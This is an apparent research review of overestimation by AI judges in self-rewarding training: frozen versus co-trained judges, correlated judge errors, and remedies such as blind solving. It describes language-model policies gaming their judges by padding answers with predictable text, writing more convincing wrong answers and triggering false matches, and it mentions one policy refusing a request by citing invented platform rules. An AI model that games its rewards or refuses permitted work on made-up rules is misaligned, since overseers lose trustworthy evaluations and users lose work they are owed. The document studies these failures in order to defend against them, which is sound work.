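In a small example, one state leads back to itself, every reward is zero, γ is 0.9, and four actions are equally good. The target network's estimates start with independent normal errors of standard deviation σ, and every refresh brings new errors of the same size. The largest of the four errors averages 1.03σ, so the first target is too high by 0.9 × 1.03σ, or 0.93σ, on average. After one refresh, the copied estimates already include that bias and taking the maximum adds more, so the next target is too high by 1.76σ. The bias eventually approaches 9.3σ.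 Longer intervals between refreshes slow this rise but don't lower its limit, unless the extra training also makes the errors smaller. If the copy never refreshes, the bias stays at 0.93σ, so freezing stops the overestimation from compounding but doesn't remove it.

In Double DQN, the delay also serves to make the two estimates differ. Just after a refresh the networks are identical, so the method temporarily reverts to Q-learning. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver therefore raised the refresh interval from 10,000 frames to 30,000 in their tuned version.

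Even so, an old copy of a network may be too similar to provide a useful second estimate. When Fujimoto and colleagues adapted Double DQN to robot control, where the policy changes slowly, it overestimated about as much as a method with no correction. TD3 instead trains two critics and uses the lower value:

$$y=r+\gamma\min\big(Q_1(s',a'),\,Q_2(s',a')\big)$$

Suppose one judge picks the best of four equally good answers and a second judge scores the winner, with independent errors of the same standard deviation, σ. On average, the first judge's score is too high by 1.03σ, the second's is correct, and the lower of the two is too low by 0.13σ. Fujimoto and colleagues prefer underestimates because the policy avoids actions that look bad, so those errors spread less. When TD3 no longer took the lower of its two estimates, its average return on simulated robots fell from 4,185 to 850 for Ant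 and from 3,305 to 1,837 for Hopper, but rose slightly for HalfCheetah.

*Double Q-learning for Value-based Deep Reinforcement Learning, Revisited* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) compared Double DQN with two versions that train both value estimates, on 57 Atari games. Double DQN overestimated most. A network with two output layers on a shared body overestimated slightly less, while two separate networks overestimated far less and often underestimated. Sharing a body may make the two estimates' errors similar, but the shared network also trained on twice as many examples per update, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sharing. Both new versions outscored Double DQN overall, and the shared network had the higher median score of the two despite overestimating more.

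### What remains in preference pairs

A frozen judge never trains on its own scores, so self-rewarding training with one has no counterpart to the rise from 0.93σ to 9.3σ. DPO and GRPO only compare answers with one another, so inflating every score equally doesn't matter either, unless the scores hit the top of the scale. Errors can do harm only if they differ between answers to the same prompt.

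Some of those errors are noise that changes each time the judge scores an answer. Averaging three judgments, as Yuan and colleagues did, reduces independent noise from σ to 0.58σ. Averaging does not reduce a fixed error, such as a preference for long answers.

The difference between random and fixed errors grows over several rounds. Suppose two answers are equally good and the judge compares them once a round for ten rounds. If its choices are random, one answer typically ends up about three labels ahead. If it has a fixed preference for one answer, that answer gets all ten labels. A frozen judge repeats its fixed errors in every round, so more rounds don't average them out. A co-trained judge could lose such an error as it learns, but it could also train on its own mistaken verdict and favour the answer more strongly, as in the log-probability example of Wang and colleagues.

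Selection can still improve answers when the judge's only flaw is noise. Suppose the true quality of the answers to a prompt and the judge's errors each have a standard deviation of 1. The top-scoring answer of four then scores 1.46 above average, and the top-scoring answer of 16 scores 2.50 above average. In both cases, half of the lead comes from true quality and half is overstatement, so taking more samples increases both. If the errors vary much more than the quality does, almost all of the lead is overstatement.

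### Choosing among sixteen programs

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) measured this overstatement without training anything. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 recent problems from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark. The same model then judged all 1,920 programs without seeing the unit tests that determined whether they worked. For each sample size, Zhou randomly picked one program that the judge accepted and compared the judge's pass rate with the true one.

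| | One program | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Share that passed the unit tests | 27% | 29% |
| Share that the judge accepted | about 47% | about 88% |
| Gap | 0.20 | 0.588 |

The 95% confidence interval for the final gap was 0.506 to 0.669, and the gap was similar when Zhou regenerated the programs with other random seeds. Neither the policy nor the judge changed during the experiment, so judge drift can't explain the gap, and freezing the judge would not have reduced it.

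More attempts give a judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge has an independent 10% chance of accepting each wrong program, it has an 81% chance of accepting at least one of 16. This judge accepted about 45% of wrong programs in a separate test on the same problems. Its mistakes must have clustered by problem, because it rejected all 16 programs on about 12% of problems.

The small gain in true quality may not be entirely due to the judge. Selection can't help on problems where the model wrote no working program, and a 1.7-billion-parameter model probably had many of those. The judge also only accepted or rejected programs, so it couldn't rank the ones it accepted. Finer scores might have led to better choices.

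Changing the judge or its prompt changed the size of the gap. On the same 1,920 programs, the best-of-16 gap was 0.378 for Qwen3-8B and 0.522 for Gemma-3-12B. For Llama-3.1-8B, it was −0.106 with a strict prompt and 0.722 with a lenient one. A negative gap means the judge rejected too many working programs, so the strict prompt replaced overestimation with underestimation.

Zhou also required the judge to commit to its own solution before judging. This resembles double Q-learning, because the judge forms a second estimate that shouldn't depend on the program under review. The gap fell from 0.378 to 0.227 for the 8-billion-parameter judge but rose from 0.588 to 0.637 for the original judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

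### When judges make the same mistakes

A second judge corrects the bias only as far as its errors differ from the first judge's. Suppose one judge chooses the best of several equally good answers, a second judge scores the winner, and both have normal errors of the same size. The inflation in the second score is the single-judge inflation multiplied by the correlation between their errors:

| Correlation between the judges' errors | Best of 4 | Best of 16 |
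|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.51σ | 0.88σ |
| 0.9 | 0.93σ | 1.59σ |
| 1 | 1.03σ | 1.77σ |

DPO trains on which answer in a pair is labeled better, so less inflated scores don't improve it unless the labels also become more accurate. The second judge therefore has to affect the labels, for example by removing pairs on which the two judges disagree, as in the agreement filter of Zhou, Guo and colleagues. Suppose each judge gets 20 of 100 pairs wrong. If their mistakes are independent, they agree on 68 pairs, of which four (6%) are wrong. If they share 12 of their 20 mistakes, they agree on 84 pairs, of which 14% are wrong. If they share all 20, they agree on every pair, so the filter removes nothing.

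Language models share many mistakes. Zhou tested a panel of Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B on wrong programs. All three models accepted the same 16.4% of them, 2.38 times as many as would be expected if their errors were independent, and a similar panel did worse on mathematics answers after self-play training. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overstate the accuracy of weaker models because they mark a wrong answer as correct when they would have given it themselves. Some judges also significantly overstated the accuracy of models from their own provider. A model judging its own answers is an extreme case of this.

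Research on ensembles of reward models reaches a similar conclusion. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles reduced overoptimisation compared with a single reward model. Ensembles worked better when their members came from different pretraining runs than when they differed only in fine-tuning, but neither kind stopped the policy from exploiting errors that all the members shared. Two snapshots from one self-rewarding run have the same pretraining and much of the same fine-tuning, so they would probably make a weaker ensemble than either kind.

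*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that if the reward models are right on average, the true reward of a policy trained on the mean of $n$ models approaches the best achievable at a rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$, so quadrupling the number of models halves the bound on the shortfall. If the models share a bias, training converges to the policy that the biased reward favours. Correlated errors also limit how much averaging helps. If every pair of judges has errors with a correlation of 0.4, nine judges reduce the error variance only as much as about two independent ones, and adding more judges can never reduce it by more than the equivalent of 2.5 independent ones.

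Disagreement between judges is an incomplete warning sign for the same reason. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that disagreement reveals errors specific to one judge but not errors common to all of them. A rule that lowers the reward whenever judges disagree would miss an answer that every judge overrates to a similar degree.

Training can lead a policy to such answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on its own evaluations, then repeated the experiment with several evaluators. The group's reward was smoother, but in both runs accuracy on GSM8K rose at first and then declined while the reward kept rising.

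### Whether conservative training helps

If no better judge is available, developers can try to keep the policy away from answers the judge is likely to overrate, usually by training with a large β. *Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) reports that this can backfire.

Researchers trained three copies of Qwen3-14B with DPO on existing preference data, using β values of 0.310, 1.000 and 2.379. They then trained each copy further on GSM8K problems, using the average score of three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models as the reward. To measure reward hacking, they divided the reward and the true accuracy by their starting values, subtracted the accuracy ratio from the reward ratio, and added up the positive differences over the run. The totals were 31.1, 43.0 and 145.8, so the most conservative policy showed the most reward hacking.

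This is weak evidence that conservatism caused the damage. The study used one model family and reported no repeated runs. Three totals would fall into increasing order by chance one time in six. The penalty in the second stage also increased with β, so the three runs differed in more than their earlier training.

The measure itself is a bigger problem because it divides by the starting value. The reward models learned only from differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score would leave training unchanged but change the measure. A rise of 0.5 counts as 5 from a start of 0.1 and as 0.05 from a start of 10. In the low-β run, the difference swung to about −3 million, which suggests that one of the starting values was close to zero. The totals also leave out negative differences, even though the differences were negative for most of the training.

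The proposed explanation is also doubtful. Sahoo and colleagues argue that a large β makes the policy's answers less varied, which leaves fewer ways for it to genuinely improve. But the three policies had almost the same entropy, a measure of variety, before the second stage, and the most conservative one gained entropy during it. The proof in the paper's appendix also shows that entropy rises with β, which contradicts their explanation. A clearer test would give all three policies the same penalty in the second stage, repeat each run with several seeds, and compare their accuracy directly.

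## Why frozen judges hold in some experiments and are exploited in others

Two experiments on mathematics problems seem to support opposite conclusions about whether to freeze the judge. Shafayat and colleagues found that taking the labels from a frozen model prevented a collapse. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) found that freezing the judge caused a collapse.

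### Votes from a fixed model

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 16 problems per update and set each label by a vote among 32 answers. The collapse on DAPO began when the policy had seen only 37% to 55% of the dataset, so it had probably not seen any problem twice yet. It had learned a behavior that carried over to new problems, and after 1,200 updates its final answer to every problem was 1.

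In the frozen version, the base model voted on the problems before training, and the researchers stored its majority answers as labels. Training against these labels stayed stable and reached about the same accuracy as training on the changing votes. A policy that answers 1 to every problem always matches the majority of its own answers, but against stored labels it earns a reward only when the label is 1.

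Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains how a policy can slide into giving one answer everywhere. In Ding's model, every problem has the same two possible answers, X and Y, and $p$ is the probability that the policy answers X. With three votes per problem, the average push towards X is proportional to:

$$p\,(1-p)\,(2p-1)$$

The push is positive (towards X) when X is already the more likely answer and negative (towards Y) when Y is. Suppose the policy answers X 60% of the time on half the problems and 40% of the time on the rest, so the pushes balance. A chance update then makes X five percentage points more likely on every problem. The push towards X on the first half is now 0.068, while the push towards Y on the second half is only 0.025. Because the policy uses the same weights for all the problems, X becomes more likely on all of them.

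Ding doesn't analyse stored labels, but the model is easy to extend to them. If the first half of the problems are labelled X and the second half Y, the size of each push is $p(1-p)$. After the same chance update, the push towards X is 0.228 and the push towards Y is 0.248, so training reverses that update instead of amplifying it.

In the voting version, a shared push stops growing once the policy gives its most common answer to each problem more than about 79% of the time. In a larger dataset, each problem gets a smaller share of the training and takes longer to reach that point, so the push can grow for longer. This fits He and colleagues' finding that small datasets avoid collapse. It also fits another test by Shafayat and colleagues, in which training on the easiest third of DAPO, where the votes were already lopsided, showed no collapse in three passes. When Ding trained a small Transformer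 without labels, removing the shared direction from the network prevented collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back.

Stored labels can still be wrong. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two causes. The model's most common answer may be wrong, or a small sample of votes may miss that answer. Taking more votes fixes only the second problem. Freezing the labels fixes neither, but it stops the policy from changing a correct label to a wrong one.

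### A frozen confidence score

Zhao and colleagues rewarded answers for *self-certainty*, a measure of how confidently a model predicts each successive token of an answer. For an answer with $|o|$ tokens and a vocabulary of $|V|$ possible tokens, it is:

$$-\frac{1}{|o|\,|V|}\sum_{i=1}^{|o|}\sum_{j=1}^{|V|}\log\big(|V|\,p_{ij}\big)$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the probability the model gives to token $j$ at position $i$. The score is zero when every token is equally likely. With a vocabulary of four tokens, probabilities of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 score 0.05, while 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 score about 2.1.

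The experiment compared two sources for these probabilities, the fixed base model and the current policy. With the base model as judge, the policy learned to exploit this judge around the 100th update by adding a second problem that was already solved after answering the question. Answers became much longer and accuracy collapsed. With the current policy as judge, training stayed stable.

The policy can raise its self-certainty score by adding easily predicted text, because the score is an average over tokens. If a 300-token solution averages 1.0 and the policy adds 300 easily predicted tokens that average 2.0, the score rises to 1.5 without any change to the answer.

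It is less clear why the co-trained judge resisted the trick, since an already solved problem should be easy for the current policy to predict too. Other results in the same paper suggest that co-training gives limited protection. Qwen2.5-7B tended to move on to an unrelated problem even before training, and it did so more under the co-trained judge. Zhao and colleagues stopped this by simplifying the system prompt, lowering the learning rate and sampling more answers per problem. When they replaced self-certainty with the current model's average log-probability per token, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy exploited the reward by writing longer answers.

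### Whether the judge reads the answer

The results may have differed because one frozen judge supplied fixed labels while the other scored the policy's answers. This explanation is inferred from comparing the papers, and neither tested it. The stored votes were fixed before the policy answered, so nothing it wrote could change them. The frozen confidence judge scored each answer after it was written, so the policy could raise its score by changing the text, even though the judge's weights stayed the same.

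| | Judge frozen | Judge changes with the policy |
|---|---|---|
| **Supplies a label for the question** | Stable (Shafayat and colleagues) | Collapsed (Shafayat and colleagues) |
| **Scores the answer it reads** | Exploited (Zhao and colleagues) | Stable with small models, unstable at first with larger ones (Zhao and colleagues) |

On this account, freezing a label protects it completely from the policy, while freezing a scorer prevents drift but leaves the scorer open to exploitation. Exploitation isn't inevitable. Simonds and colleagues' frozen snapshot kept tracking the true reward when its prompt was explicit enough, and Chu and colleagues' frozen judge levelled off. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) reports a similar split outside language models. A frozen reward model was enough in tasks where it captured the true reward, but the policy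 exploited it in a task where it didn't.

### Other differences between the experiments

The two studies also differed in model, dataset, batch size, reward and training length, and any of these could have affected the results.

Batch size alone can't explain either comparison, because each paper reports freezing as the main change between its two runs. But smaller batches make updates noisier, which could affect whether a policy learns to exploit its judge. Zhao and colleagues used 224 answers per update in their frozen-judge test, compared with 896 in their main runs and 512 in the voting experiment. In Ding's model, the number of problems that training can include before collapse depends only weakly on batch size. However, very small batches led to early collapse in He and colleagues' tests, so the model may not capture the full effect.

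Training length matters more for the co-trained judges. The policy exploited the frozen confidence judge after about 22,000 answers, whereas the changing votes took at least 200,000 answers to fail. Zhao and colleagues' longest reported comparison with the co-trained judge used about 105,000 answers (two passes over 7,500 problems, with seven answers each), so the judge's stability there is weak evidence about longer runs. Changing votes also looked safe in their one-pass run, where a policy trained on its own votes scored 63.6% on MATH500, the same as with an answer key.

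The kind of reward might explain some of the contrast. A vote gives 0 or 1 for the final answer, while self-certainty gives a continuous score that every token can affect, so the policy has more ways to raise it. To separate this from the effect of freezing, researchers would have to train one model on one dataset with all four combinations in the table, and make the scorer's reward binary as well.

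Later studies test parts of the explanation. The frozen teacher in *Co-rewarding* also supplied vote labels without reading the policy's answers, and its labels stayed reliable while the current policy's did not. The experiment with frozen votes by He and colleagues is an exception. It collapsed, though its tiny batches may have been the cause.

*Don't Peek at the Answer* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues instead that voting collapses because training directly raises the probability of the answer tokens that win the vote. Its method, OM-GRPO, still takes labels from the current policy but applies no policy-gradient update to the tokens inside the final answer, so the policy has to change its reasoning to change its answer. Training stayed stable on all three models tested. On Qwen2.5-7B, OM-GRPO averaged 43.3% over nine benchmarks, compared with 41.4% for ordinary voting and 43.9% for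 training with an answer key. The voting score came from the best checkpoint, so the comparison understates the advantage of a method that doesn't collapse.

This result shows that stability doesn't require frozen labels. It also fits the idea that the policy's influence over its labels is the problem, because the method removes the easiest way to use that influence. The policy could still learn reasoning that leads to the same answer every time. OM-GRPO also rewards each answer by its share of the votes instead of giving full or no reward, which may account for some of the improvement.

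### More convincing wrong answers

Zhou's experiment with 16 programs per problem involved no training, but Zhou also ran a self-play loop on GSM8K with Qwen3-4B as both policy and judge. The policy ran with reasoning mode off and returned only a final answer with a short trace. This cut its accuracy to about 21% and left many wrong answers that training could make more persuasive.

In each of two rounds, the policy wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions, the judge accepted or rejected them without an answer key, and DPO trained the policy to prefer the accepted answers. Zhou then tested the policy on 1,319 other questions, using correct answers that neither the policy nor the judge had seen. The share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy went from 21% to 20%. When Zhou trained the policy with an answer key instead of the judge, accuracy rose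 by three points and the gap between the judge's pass rate and accuracy barely changed. So the judge's rewards, rather than DPO alone, caused the gap to widen.

The judge was the same model as the policy and could have become more lenient during training, so Zhou had the original judge mark a subset of answers from before and after. Its false-positive rate on the policy's wrong answers rose from 65% to 89%. The rate rose from 44% to 93% with an 8-billion-parameter model and from 60% to 89% with a 14-billion-parameter model. Because the judge was identical in each comparison, the answers must have become more convincing. The wrong answers it accepted after training were shorter and neatly laid out, with errors in the arithmetic.

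This experiment used a frozen judge for measurement, not training. But Zhou also trained the Qwen policy against a separate Llama judge, whose pass rate ended up 40 points above the true accuracy. That judge gave binary verdicts, so a policy can exploit a scorer even when the reward isn't continuous.

### Other judges accept the same errors

Wrong answers that fooled the Qwen judge also fooled judges not used in training. The table shows the share of wrong and right answers each judge accepted before and after self-play in one of Zhou's three runs.

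| Judge | Wrong answers, before | Wrong answers, after | Right answers, before | Right answers, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 65% | 91% | 96% | 97% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% | 95% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% | 75% | 65% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% | 97% | 97% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 44% | 55% | 75% | 64% |

The strictest way to combine three judges is to accept an answer only if all three accept it. After self-play, this panel still accepted 55% of wrong answers and only 64% of right ones, so it barely distinguished them. Averaged over the three runs, it accepted 65% of wrong answers. The Llama judge's results are more mixed than the others, because it accepted only slightly more wrong answers but also rejected more right ones.

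Using the panel as the training reward raised the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted from 41% to 73% on a smaller test set. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, rose from 56% to 85%. Zhou attributes this to all these judges responding to how plausible an answer looks. If training makes an answer look more plausible, it becomes more likely to pass every judge at once, and any rule that simply combines their votes will have the same weakness.

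### Making the judge answer first

Zhou next changed how the judge reached its verdict. When told to recompute the solution and reject the answer if uncertain, the judge still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2% in another version, which kept the policy's answer visible but required the judge to write down its own answer first and accept only if the two matched.

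That test used 128 questions, so 1.2% is about one wrong answer. In a larger test, the judge solved all 1,319 questions without seeing the policy's answers, a method Zhou calls blind solving. The judge's false-positive rate was 1.2% before self-play and 1.0% after, and it accepted 97% of right answers.

A judge that answers independently can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake itself. Its false-positive rate (FPR) therefore has a ceiling:

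$$\text{FPR}\le 1-\text{the judge's own accuracy}$$

The judge solved 93% of the questions, so if it had worked each one out independently, it would have agreed with a wrong answer at most about 7% of the time. The rate would have been lower still because two wrong answers to the same question usually differ. With the recompute prompt, the rate was 71.9%, about ten times that ceiling, so the judge can't have been solving the problems independently, whatever its instructions were.

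The bound holds only if the judge's accuracy is measured on questions that the policy gets wrong, and those questions change during training. Suppose a judge answers 93 out of 100 questions correctly and the policy learns to copy all its answers. The policy is then wrong on seven questions, and the judge accepts all seven wrong answers, a false-positive rate of 100%. But rewarded wrong answers still can't exceed 7% of all answers, and this limit is the more useful guarantee for training.

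The result is strong evidence that a judge's independence from the policy's answer matters more than when the judge was last updated. Marking with the original judge left the false-positive rate at 89%, while making the judge answer first almost eliminated false positives. Blind solving also connects the two halves of the earlier comparison, because a fixed judge could solve every problem before training and its stored answers would then be frozen labels, like the votes of Shafayat and colleagues.

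Having the judge write its own answer without seeing the policy's isn't always enough, though. If the judge shares the policy's current weights and the policy starts answering 1 to everything, the judge will also answer 1 and accept the policy's answer. Votes from the current policy fail in the same way, even though each answer is written independently. Zhou's loop ran for only two rounds, which is probably too short to rule out this failure. A separate or frozen solver avoids it because training the policy doesn't change the solver's weights.

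The comparison may also overstate the benefit of independence, because a judge that answers first can also do more reasoning. In a later experiment, the ordinary judge could write up to 256 tokens, while the blind solver had its reasoning mode on and could write up to 2,048. A fairer test would give both judges the same budget.

### Blind solving as a training reward

Zhou then repeated the self-play loop with blind solving as the reward. Over three runs and two rounds, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, but the policy's accuracy stayed roughly flat. The policy may have had little chance to improve, because reasoning was switched off and each round had only 128 training questions.

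The experiment with Gemma-3-12B as policy and ordinary judge produced less consistent inflation. In three of five runs, the judge's pass rate rose from about 65% to between 81% and 86%, with no significant change in accuracy. In the other two, the pass rate fell slightly. This fits Lyu and colleagues' finding that a policy exploits a weakness only if it already produces the necessary kind of answer often enough. Blind solving with a separate Qwen3-4B judge prevented inflation in all three runs where Zhou tried it, but one of those runs used a seed that had shown no inflation with the ordinary judge, so the remedy was clearly needed in only two.

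The problem was also smaller for accurate policies. The gap between a judge's pass rate and the true accuracy is:

$$\text{gap}=(1-A)\,\text{FPR}-A\,\text{FNR}$$

where $A$ is the policy's accuracy and FNR is the share of right answers that the judge rejects. The gap can't exceed $1-A$, because only wrong answers can inflate the pass rate. When Zhou let the Qwen policies reason before answering, their accuracy was 76% to 88% before self-play and the final gap was only 9 to 13 points. On TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions on which the policy started at 89%, the judge slightly underestimated accuracy.

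A judge can still be unreliable when the gap is small. In one of the runs with reasoning, it still accepted 54% of wrong answers after self-play, but there were fewer wrong answers to accept. The gap could widen again if a developer moved the same policy and judge to harder problems.

The judge also has to be able to solve the problems, which the smallest judge in Zhou's coding experiment mostly couldn't do. The comparison between the two answers has to be hard to manipulate as well. One verifier that Lyu and colleagues studied was meant to compare each answer with a correct reference answer, yet it accepted a single opening brace on 63% of problems. An independent answer offers little protection if a language model makes the comparison and the policy's text can cause it to declare a match. Zhou's remedy requires an exact match, which a simple program can check.

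### Open-ended writing

A judge can't grade an essay by exact match. It could write its own essay first, but the policy's essay might be different and just as good, so a mismatch wouldn't show that anything was wrong.

Zhou suggests having the judge commit to written criteria or executable tests instead. For the request that Liu, Yu and colleagues' policy refused, the criteria might require an essay of at least 350 words on habits that lead to success. If the judge wrote these down before seeing the answer, the policy couldn't use invented platform rules to add an exemption. A program could count the words, but a language model would still have to judge whether the text was an essay on the right subject. Committing to criteria therefore limits the policy's ways of influencing the verdict, but doesn't turn that verdict into a fixed label.

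A few of the criteria could depend on facts the policy doesn't control. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for problems with definite answers by giving more weight in the vote to answers an outside tool confirms. The same approach could check the quotations, dates or calculations in an essay, but not whether the essay is well written.

Another possibility is round-trip training, which *Round-trip Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies to chemistry. A frozen model works backwards from the policy's output, and the reward depends on recovering the original input. That input is fixed before the policy answers, as a label is. For writing, a frozen model could try to reconstruct the user's request from the essay. This would catch an essay on the wrong subject, but a dull essay would pass as easily as a good one, and a policy could also earn the reward by restating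 the request. The chemistry work didn't compare its frozen judge with a co-trained one.

Seeing earlier evaluations of a piece of writing can also bias a judge's scores. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) gave eight language models information about earlier evaluations of the text they were judging, including random scores. Seven of them scored the text lower on average, and the effect was clearer in creative writing than in code review. In a separate test with GPT-4.1, neither a warning nor a request to reason step by step reduced the effect, much as the recompute prompt failed in Zhou's experiment. A panel of judges is therefore more useful if each judge scores the text before seeing the others' scores.

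Updating the judge might help it recognise new ways the policy exploits it, but *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that a policy and judge can settle on shared errors as they adapt to each other, and recommends anchoring them to outside preferences. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that feedback becomes easier to exploit as it relies less on independent evidence. For writing, that evidence would probably have to include ratings from people who read a sample of the policy's latest answers without seeing the judge's scores.
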